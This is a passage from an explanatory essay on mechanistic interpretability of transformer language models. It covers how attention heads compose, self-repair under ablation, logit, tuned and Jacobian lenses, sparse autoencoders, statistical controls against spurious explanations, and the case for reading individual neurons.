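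| Heads on the route | Number of routes | Total strength if each head passes on 1% | Total strength if each head passes on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 1.44 | 14.4 |
| 6 | 2.8 billion | 0.003 | 2,759 |
| 12 | 8.9 trillion | 0.000000000009 | 8.9 |

At 1%, the trillions of routes through twelve heads contribute practically nothing, but at 10%, routes through about six heads contribute more than the direct ones. The number of routes is the same in both cases, so we can only find out how many matter by measuring a trained model.

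### How heads in different layers combine

Elhage and colleagues call it composition when one head uses another's output. The residual stream is a sum of what earlier components wrote, c₁ + c₂ + ⋯, so each of them adds its own part to a later head's query:

Qx = Qc₁ + Qc₂ + ⋯

The same holds for keys and values. In Q-composition, an earlier head affects what a later head looks for. In K-composition, it affects which positions match, as when one head marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt and a later head uses that mark to find the name. In V-composition, it affects what the later head copies.

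GPT-2 small processes the sentence about Mary and John in a chain of such steps. Some heads detect that the second "John" repeats an earlier name. Others use V-composition to copy this information to the end of the sentence, where it enters the queries of the heads that copy names and steers them away from "John". Someone who looked only at these last heads would see attention to "Mary" but not the reason for it.

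In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) recovered these connections from a single run of the model by passing credit for the output backwards through queries, keys and values. Their method gave the right name the most credit in 97 of 100 sentences for GPT-2 small, and in all 100 for Pythia models with 410 million parameters or more. It also cancelled the credit for the second "John" but not for the first. This pattern did not appear in control sentences with three different names.

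Perhaps only a few of the possible connections matter for a given step. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, found that most earlier heads in GPT-2 small write something into the parts of the stream that a later head reads. In this earlier version of their signal-tracing method, they discarded the largest set of an attention score's 64 terms whose sum was zero or less. Usually 20 or fewer terms remained, often only 2 or 3, and these generally led back to a small set of earlier heads. The study covers one task and leaves out the MLP layers, but it suggests that 23 trillion greatly overstates the complexity of this decision.

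### Removing and swapping layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted one layer or swapped two neighbouring layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They ran each model on a million tokens of text. Without retraining, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, which suggests that not every layer depends closely on the one before it.

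The first layer was an exception. Deleting it or swapping it with another layer made the predictions close to random, perhaps because it finishes turning tokens into usable vectors. In Pythia, swapping the last two layers was just as harmful. In the middle of the models, swapping two layers did less damage than deleting one, so some of their operations may work in either order.

Lad and colleagues suspect that the residual stream lets training build many shallow sub-networks that vote on the output, so that losing one does little harm. The comparison with voting is loose because, as a commenter on the forum post *The Residual Expansion* pointed out, the members of a true ensemble are independent, whereas routes through a network overlap and removing one can change what another computes.

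Larger and newer models also tolerate missing layers, depending on the task. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) cites an experiment in which Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers with little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Removing them did harm performance on mathematics, so a layer that seems unnecessary on one test may be needed on another.

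### How self-repair hides a component's role

When researchers removed the heads that copy the right name in GPT-2 small, other heads began to copy it instead. Researchers call it self-repair when later components make up for the loss of an earlier one. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) named it after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studied it further.

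McGrath and colleagues illustrate the problem with an output y = x + f, where x comes from one component and f from a later one. Suppose x is normally 3. If f is 0 when x is present and 3 when x is removed, y is always 3. If f always equals −x, y is always 0. Removing x doesn't change y in either case, even though x produced the whole output in the first and the later component cancelled x in the second. They found that these simple circuits describe what happens in real language models surprisingly well.

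Self-repair in real models can be partial. In this invented example, head A raises the logit of "Mary" above that of "John" by 3.0, and a later head B acts only when A's contribution is missing.

| Run | From A | From B | From the rest | "Mary" minus "John" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| A removed | 0 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| B removed | 3.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| A removed, B held at its original value | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

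Removing A lowers the difference by only 0.6, a fifth of what A contributed. Removing B changes nothing. A researcher who removed one head at a time would conclude that neither matters much, although together they account for most of the preference. Removing A while holding B at its original value reveals A's contribution, but it puts the network in a state it would not normally reach.

When Kamath and colleagues stopped Claude 3.5 Haiku from repeating "Sally", they could get the same effect by intervening on fewer than half as many heads if they froze the attention weights of all the other heads. A small effect from deleting a layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer was contributing nothing. Methods that trace an unaltered run, such as those of Chen and colleagues and of Franco and Crovella, avoid this problem, but they need separate evidence that the connections they find have causal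 effects.

### What later layers build on

Csordás and colleagues looked beyond the final output. They skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time and measured how much each later layer's contribution to the residual stream changed. If h is the stream in the normal run and h̄ the stream after skipping an earlier layer, the relative change in layer l's contribution is

‖(hₗ₊₁ − hₗ) − (h̄ₗ₊₁ − h̄ₗ)‖ / ‖hₗ₊₁ − hₗ‖

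A large value means that layer l relied on the skipped layer, directly or indirectly. Each value is the largest found at any position in ten school mathematics problems, so that even a rare dependence would count.

Layers in the first half of the model depended strongly on one another. Layers in the second half affected later layers much less, although skipping them changed the predicted probabilities about as much. In a second test, Csordás and colleagues skipped layers only for tokens up to a certain position and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half had little effect on those tokens, except for some layers at the very top. They conclude that the first half gathers and combines information, while the second half mostly makes separate adjustments to the prediction for the current token.

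The experiments also tested whether harder problems use more layers. The average depth of the layers that mattered did not change with the difficulty of a mathematics problem or the number of steps in a factual question. In linear maps trained between a shallow Qwen model and a deeper one, layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the deeper model seemed to spread similar work over more layers.

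*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found similar under-use of depth in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained to reason at length. It also calls for better measures of depth, which matters here because a layer can be useful without changing what later layers do.

If the second half of a model mostly adds separate adjustments, the model should be easier to explain than we would expect from its number of layers, because there are fewer long chains of dependent steps to follow. The final probabilities would still result from the sum of many small changes, and no single layer would determine them.

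### Layers that take back earlier work

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that neighbouring layers often cancel part of what the other adds to the residual stream. Many accounts of transformers assume instead that each layer adds information for later layers to use. They measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that different layers add, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Over about 100,000 tokens, the average between neighbouring layers was around −0.2, and for some pairs it was as low as −0.4. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

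If two layers add vectors of length 10 with a cosine similarity of −0.2, the second cancels 2 of the first's 10 units. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Deleting the first layer would then remove both its 10 units and the correction of 2, for a net change of 8, so measuring the layer's effect by removing it again understates its contribution.

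The effect appeared in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, but not in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. It develops during training; in OLMo 7B it was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%. In Llama 3.1 8B it was more common for tokens whose meaning depends on context. A line break triggered an average of 12.4 corrections across the layers, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability".

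Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several interpretations and the next removes those that do not fit. Whatever the reason, a concept found in the stream after one layer may be gone after the next, which is a problem for any method that reads a single layer. GPT-2, the model researchers have studied most, also seems a poor guide here because it lacks a mechanism that most newer families share.

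### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Instead of removing layers, researchers can try to read what the residual stream contains on the way. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes the vector hₗ after layer l and applies the model's own final step to it, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

logit lens(hₗ) = softmax(W norm(hₗ))

W is the matrix that turns the last vector into logits, and norm is the usual rescaling. The result is a ranked list of tokens for every layer. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) lists some findings from decoding intermediate layers this way. Predictions gradually become more accurate across layers. Models working in languages other than English often pass through a stage that resembles English. When a prompt contains wrong examples, the predictions go wrong only after a certain layer.

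The logit lens assumes that a direction in the residual stream means the same thing at every depth, which is roughly true near the final layer but often false earlier. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which the unspoken intermediate step was "Mars" and the answer was "red". In the later layers, the logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red", but before 58% of the model's depth it showed fragments such as "vah" and "valea". A reader could mistake this failure of the lens for evidence that the model had not started on the problem.

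The tuned lens corrects for this by training a linear map Tₗ and a constant bₗ for each layer:

tuned lens(hₗ) = softmax(W norm(Tₗhₗ + bₗ))

This lens is trained to match the model's final output as closely as possible, so it predicts that output from an early layer better than other lenses of its kind. Researchers have detected malicious inputs by tracking how its predictions change from layer to layer.

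But predicting the output is different from showing how the model reaches it. In the same example, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the depth onward, and the intermediate step, "Mars", was pushed down the list. Gurnee and colleagues also found that in the earliest layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the constant bₗ, which is the same for every input. Its output there mostly reflected which tokens are common.

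### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, was Gurnee and colleagues' own proposal. It estimates what a vector would cause the model to say, now or later in the text. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change, which here gives the amount by which each entry of the final vector would move after a small change to each entry of an earlier one. The researchers calculated it for many positions in 1,000 passages of text and took the average:

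Jₗ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t],  t′ ≥ t

J-lens(hₗ) = softmax(W norm(Jₗhₗ))

Here t is the vector's position, and t′ is the same position or a later one. The average is meant to keep what the vector generally tends to make the model say and to remove what depends on a single passage.

The J-lens and the logit lens can decode the same vector differently. Suppose a stream has two entries, which the final matrix decodes as "cat" and "Mars", and the later layers usually move the content of the first entry to the second. The logit lens decodes an early vector of (1, 0) as "cat". The J-lens first multiplies the vector by Jₗ, which gives (0, 1), and then decodes the result as "Mars", the word the model would tend to output.

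In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed "spider" while the model was completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the lens's direction for "spider" with its direction for "ant" and left the rest of the vector unchanged. The answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with one unstated step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

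Exchanging the steps took effect about 17 percent earlier than exchanging the answers. This is evidence against the objection that the "spider" direction already contains some "8", because then both exchanges should work at the same depth. The J-lens also found more of the known steps than the logit lens on all six kinds of test, though only by a small margin for questions like the one about the spider.

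### Where Jacobian readings mislead

A concept can appear in the J-lens without affecting the output. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and asked it either to name a famous author in the passage's language or to continue the passage. "Spanish" appeared in the lens in both cases. When they swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

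The lens can also miss information that the model is using, so an empty reading doesn't prove that the information is absent or unused. When the model was continuing a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. Yet no numbers appeared in the lens until the researchers asked how long the lines were.

The readings are also limited because each is a list of single tokens. "Blackmail" shows up only as "black", and a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. *Verbalizable Representations* also describes some readings that its researchers could not interpret. The directions active in the lens at one time account for less than 10% of the variation in the model's vectors, so most of what the stream contains remains unread. Those directions matter far more than that for answering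 questions in several steps.

The lens also gave mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether the lens was failing or the model had nothing there to read. Blank and colleagues (2026), in *R-Lens*, changed how the Jacobians are calculated so that errors build up less on the way back through the layers. For a question about the country where sushi originated, their version showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens showed it only at layer 14, so at least some of the problem was in the lens. But Blank and colleagues saw no improvement in the smallest models they tested, and *U-Space* (2026), which uses these lenses to study uncertainty, found none in early layers.

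The J++ lens also deals with positions whose Jacobians, according to Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) in *Circuits Updates*, are so noisy that they spoil the average. They sort the vectors at each layer into clusters, calculate a Jacobian for each cluster and combine these using learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. They also adopt the change from the R-lens and filter out spurious tokens. The J++ lens found unspoken steps more reliably than either earlier version, but Ayonrinde and Lindsey caution that the result is preliminary. The lens still produces lists of tokens, so it doesn't solve the problem of missing relations.

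This lens may work less well on small models. *J-Lens*, a forum post, reports a failed replication on GPT-2, in which the logit lens ranked the correct answer higher in all 11 layers tested. The replication used 30 passages and then 150, far fewer than 1,000, but that probably doesn't explain the failure, since Gurnee and colleagues needed only 10 to beat the other lenses on Sonnet 4.5. Ranking the final answer is also a poor test of this lens, because its purpose is to find the intermediate steps. In Sonnet 4.5, too, it predicts the next token worse than the logit lens does.

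### Do layers work in stages?

Depth would be less of an obstacle if each range of layers did a recognisable kind of work, because a researcher would know where to look. Lad and colleagues propose four stages. The first layers join tokens into words and names, and the next build up information about meaning. From about the middle, the model turns this information into candidates for the next token, and the last layers remove the candidates that no longer fit.

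Several observations support this outline. Attention heads in early layers attend more to the five preceding tokens than later heads do. Neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens become common after the middle of the network, and neurons that lower it become common near the end. Csordás and colleagues, who used different tests on a different family of models, also found that behaviour changes around the middle of Llama 3.1 70B.

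Both groups used the logit lens to show that early layers make little progress towards the prediction, but the logit lens is unreliable in early layers, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. The boundaries also don't quite match. Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens and found abstract content between about 38% and 92% of the depth, a range that includes parts of both halves.

Their best evidence for a boundary comes from an experiment that uses no lens. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of the vectors for two countries and gradually changed the proportions. In early layers, the model's internal vector changed smoothly with the blend. From about 38% of the depth onward, it stayed close to one country as the proportions changed, then jumped to the other. By that depth, the model was treating the mixture as one country or the other.

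Findings conflict on what happens in the second half of a model's layers. Csordás and colleagues found no sign that models use later layers for the later steps of a calculation. But when Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49, all beyond 70% of the depth. Interventions confirmed that the calculation depended on these layers in that order. The two findings come from different models and different tests. The Llama experiments tracked how long the input tokens remained useful, so they could miss a result that the model had already stored elsewhere and was still working on. At least one large model seems to combine results in its later layers, so the claim that the second half only refines the output is too strong as a general rule.

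Even if the stages were well established, they would describe averages. Lad and colleagues warn that the stages overlap and that particular kinds of token may follow a different path. A researcher who knows that a model usually forms its candidates after the middle layers can predict where "Mary" is likely to overtake "John", but not which contributions at that depth made the difference. Finding those requires following the particular sentence through the model.

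## Experiments on what neurons and internal features represent

Following a sentence through a model explains the output only if a person can say what the parts along the way stand for. The neurons in the MLP layers are an obvious place to start, because there is a fixed number of them and anyone with the model's files can record when each is active. In most current models, a neuron computes its activation a from the vector x at one position and adds a fixed vector w to the residual stream, multiplied by a:

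a = SiLU(g·x) (u·x),  x ← x + a w

Training determines g, u and w for each neuron. SiLU is a smooth function that is close to 0 for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for strongly positive ones. The activation can be positive or negative because u·x can be, and different texts may produce each sign.

Early attempts to interpret neurons had little success. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) describes two from 2023. In a one-layer model at Anthropic, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI used a language model to describe neurons, and only about 1.7% of them were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. The best-known puzzle was a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.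 Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated things polysemantic.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition. Suppose a network has to store three concepts in two dimensions. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). To store several concepts at once, it adds their vectors. To read a concept back, it multiplies the stored vector by that concept's direction, entry by entry, and sums the products.

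| Concepts present | Stored vector | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The false readings are called interference. When A occurs alone, the network can remove them by setting negative readings to zero. When A and B occur together, each reads at half strength, and when all three concepts occur together, all three readings are zero. If the two dimensions are neurons, the first responds to all three concepts and the second to two of them.

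Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the concepts occur together. If each is independently present 1% of the time, two or more occur together in only about 1% of the cases where any is present, but this rises to 57% if each is present half the time. Interference is also much weaker in spaces with many dimensions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude, compared with 0.5 in this example.

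In 2022, researchers at Anthropic showed that training can produce this arrangement. Their toy networks used a matrix W to compress a list of concepts x into fewer dimensions and then tried to recover the list:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of constants. When many concepts were present at once, the networks stored only the most important ones, one per dimension. When concepts were rare, the networks stored more of them than they had dimensions, arranged in regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons. The experiments showed that superposition can happen, but the researchers had chosen the concepts and given the networks fewer dimensions than concepts. Nobody has a list of the concepts in a real language model.

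A neuron can also respond to unrelated things without any superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives three other possible causes. The simplest is that concepts have perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. For example, if two neurons represent concept A as (0.71, 0.71) and concept B as (0.71, −0.71), the concepts don't interfere, but both neurons respond to both concepts.

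In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where there is much more need for compression. She doubts that it occurs in the MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. If she is right, researchers need a method to separate the features in the stream but could interpret the neurons directly.

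### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

Sparse autoencoders are the main method for undoing superposition. Researchers run a language model on a large amount of text, save the vectors x from one layer, and train the autoencoder to rebuild each vector from a few internal features:

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ),  x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each entry fᵢ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_d is its direction. There are usually many more features than entries in x. Training minimizes

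‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

where the first term penalizes inaccurate reconstructions and the second penalizes using many features. The columns of W_d have to keep a fixed length, or the network could avoid the penalty by making the columns longer and the strengths smaller. Some newer versions limit the number of active features directly. Afterwards, a person or another language model looks at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and gives it a name.

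The penalty affects which features training produces. In the example above, rebuilding the vector for A and B together takes a strength of 1 for each, so the penalty is 2λ. An extra feature that points at (0.5, 0.87) rebuilds the same vector with a penalty of only λ. If A and B often occur together, training may therefore create a feature for the combination, even if the model stores only the two parts.

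In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model output statements that it was the bridge. Other features responded to errors in code or to flattery. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token. The features were much easier to describe than individual neurons, and many later methods build on this work, including attribution graphs, which link features together.

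### What the features miss

The reconstructions in Claude 3 Sonnet captured at least 65% of the variation in the model's vectors, and the missing part may be important. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when a sparse autoencoder's output replaces the original vector at one layer, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He thought that many people outside interpretability research did not realize this, perhaps partly because papers on sparse autoencoders nearly always reported the damage on a linear scale. An increase in a model's loss (its average prediction error) from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements require the most computing power. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that converting a loss into computing power is difficult.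 The estimate is also two years old, but missing information is still a problem. It prevented Kamath and colleagues from tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku recognized 1945 as the right answer.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that sparse autoencoders had performed disappointingly on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The team compared classifiers built on autoencoder features with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations. The probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompts that were not in its training data, while the feature-based classifiers did worse on those. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider move away from ambitious reverse engineering. However, a probe needs labelled examples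 of something people already know to look for, so this result is little evidence about whether autoencoders can find things that nobody thought to test.

Names based on the examples that activate a feature most strongly can also mislead. In the May 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that were both active when a Claude model was asked the colour of grass. Both seemed to be about green, judging by their top examples and the output tokens they made more likely. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other did not change it. The second feature was connected to later features for writing colour codes, and suppressing it changed the answer to a question about the code for green.

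They then collected ten groups of similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the model's answer, and they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means that it always put the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5. Given only the top examples, Opus scored 0.457, hardly better than chance. Adding the favoured output tokens and the connections to later features improved this to 0.355. The researchers present the work as preliminary, and they tested only ten groups. If the result holds up, the usual way of naming features reveals little about what they do to an output.

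### Explanations of untrained networks

Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers, which have random parameters and have learned nothing about language. The resulting features seemed about as interpretable as those from trained models when scored automatically. One likely reason is that a random network still passes on much of the real text it receives, so a feature can respond to a particular word without the network having learned anything about it. An easily named feature is therefore poor evidence of what a model learned in training.

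Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that the problem affects most of the field. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found spots in its brain that predicted the emotional scenes, because they tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. The paper lists similar results for neural networks. Some input attributions look just as plausible after researchers randomize a model's weights, probes find information in random vectors, and searches for circuits succeed in random networks.

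They propose a statistical test. Let T be any measure of how well an explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy. Researchers apply the same method to the trained model and to B random versions of it, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least T) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random versions match the trained model's score, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random versions are enough to get p below the usual threshold of 0.05 if none of them matches.

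Méloux and colleagues compared probes trained on BERT with probes trained on 100 random versions of it. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive from negative film reviews much better than chance. But none did significantly better than probes on the random networks, although those on later layers came closer. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random networks. Random networks do well here because the individual words already reveal much of the answer. The other layers may well contain information about parts of speech, but a probe's success there does not show that the network computed it.

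The right control depends on the claim. Researchers can randomize a single layer to test whether a result depends on it, or rotate vectors at random to test whether their individual entries mean anything. These controls take little compute because they don't require retraining the language model.

Passing such a test is a low bar, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge, because several incompatible explanations may all beat a random network. To make this precise, they treat an explanation e as a simple model that answers questions q about the real one, such as "what would the output be without this head?" Its average error is

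L(e) = E_q[D(true answer to q, answer from e)]

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. The explanation is identifiable if only one e, among those allowed, has the lowest error. Méloux and colleagues think that this condition fails for most common kinds of explanation, for two reasons. Probes and attributions often allow many models that fit the same data. Ablations run into networks that contain several mechanisms, each sufficient on its own, as self-repair in GPT-2 small shows. Allowing fewer kinds of explanation helps with the first problem, and more targeted interventions help with the second.

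They want researchers to state which questions an explanation is meant to answer, how large its remaining error is, and which other explanations fit equally well. They argue that many of the improvements so far, such as limits on how complex a probe can be, were statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. This is their reply to the objection that better methods will solve these problems without any new statistics. They exempt exploratory work, which produces hypotheses instead of testing them. This could cover many published examples of interesting features, as long as nobody presents them as established.

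### The case for reading neurons directly

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. He re-examines InceptionV1, the image-recognition network that supplied the first evidence for superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah had found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of neurons for dogs. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right form. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, the neuron for cats and cars apparently responds to a V shape found in both.

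He also retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to its architecture. The share of interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones used broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things as the toy experiments might lead one to expect.

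He estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, where a pole is either the positive or the negative sign of a neuron's activation. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and he does not yet understand 2% to 4%. He attributes most of the apparent mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually extends to neighbouring concepts during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

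As he says, the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. It also depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. This matters for explaining outputs. The strings "iy" and "do it yourself" have a shared history in training, but someone who sees the neuron for both active in a single text still has to work out which one it indicates.

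The essay drew both enthusiasm and criticism. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Cammarata himself agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

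In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which Cammarata also co-wrote. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish texts that activated a neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. When it used them to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token, it repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. It could also use a description to write texts that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

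Random texts are easy to tell apart from relevant ones, so the 95% result is less impressive than the other two. The simulation is a stronger test because it checks a description against the model's own behaviour. The simulation worked best where neurons were most active, which is also where they had most of their influence. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

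### What a neuron adds to the output

Some neurons that respond to unrelated texts do the same thing in all of them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospels, the fourth of which is by John. In both cases the neuron adds "John" to the residual stream. An automated description based on when the neuron activates did not mention the name.

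Researchers examined a sample of cases and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in only about 1% of them or fewer. They also found that the vector a neuron adds keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

Other researchers still find it useful to split neurons into parts, which would have little purpose if every neuron already encoded one concept. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, compare a neuron's weights with the directions for all the tokens in the vocabulary. If a neuron encodes a single concept, a few tokens match very strongly and the rest hardly at all. Their method rotates the weights to find directions with this pattern, without running the model on any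 text.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, a weakness they share with sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. However, neurons require no extra training, and they steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

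### How many neurons a prediction needs

Even if every neuron had a clear description, a prediction might depend on too many of them to follow. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. The share of neurons needed generally fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3 family, but the number needed rose.

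| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

It would take over three days, at one description per second, to read about all the neurons needed to preserve the largest Gemma 3 model's whole prediction for a single token. A contrastive question, such as "why Mary and not John?", may require far fewer neurons. As inneratom-ai acknowledges, researchers at the lab Transluce had already shown in 2025 that neuron circuits can be both small and faithful.

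The post also qualifies Goodfire's result. Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that runs for every token. If that expert is counted, their rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the models send each expert similar tokens. It is unknown whether this is also true of the model Goodfire tested.

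Results may also depend on the choice of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) suggests testing neuron descriptions on nonsense, on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to get around the model's safety training. People most need explanations when a model does something unexpected, and a description based on ordinary text might fail in those cases.

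### Models trained to be easier to read

Developers can train a model to be easier to interpret instead of trying to interpret it only after training. This applies Rudin's argument for transparency by design to the internals of a transformer. Anthropic tried this in 2022 by making the neurons in each MLP layer compete with one another. More of the neurons became easy to interpret, but the change also seemed to push other information into weak activations, where it was harder to see.

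In a November 2025 paper on weight-sparse transformers, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI limited the connections within the models. During training, they repeatedly set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one in a thousand was left in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places. They tested the models on simple Python tasks and removed as many parts as possible while keeping performance at a set level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

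In one task, the model had to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron in the first layer detected any quotation mark, and another distinguished single marks from double ones. A later attention head used the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copied the second neuron's output to the end of the text. A person can follow this circuit from input to output, which is rarely possible in an ordinary model.

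A weight-sparse model takes about 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of the same capability, so nobody is likely to replace a commercial language model with one. Making sparse models larger improves the balance between capability and readability, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, while GPT-2 small has 124 million.

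They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with linear maps that translate between the two at each layer. In early tests, changing a readable part of the sparse model and translating that change to the ordinary model had roughly the expected effect. Researchers wouldn't have to replace the ordinary model, but the sparse one would be a surrogate, so they would again have to check whether the explanation is faithful to the ordinary model.

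## Case studies that trace single outputs through a model

Knowing what single neurons or features represent is not enough to explain an output, because each output depends on the way many of them combine. Researchers have traced the whole path from input to output in only a few cases. The best known is GPT-2 small's prediction of "Mary" over "John". Wang and colleagues tried to explain it from end to end, and others have rechecked their explanation ever since.

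### How GPT-2 small finds the right name

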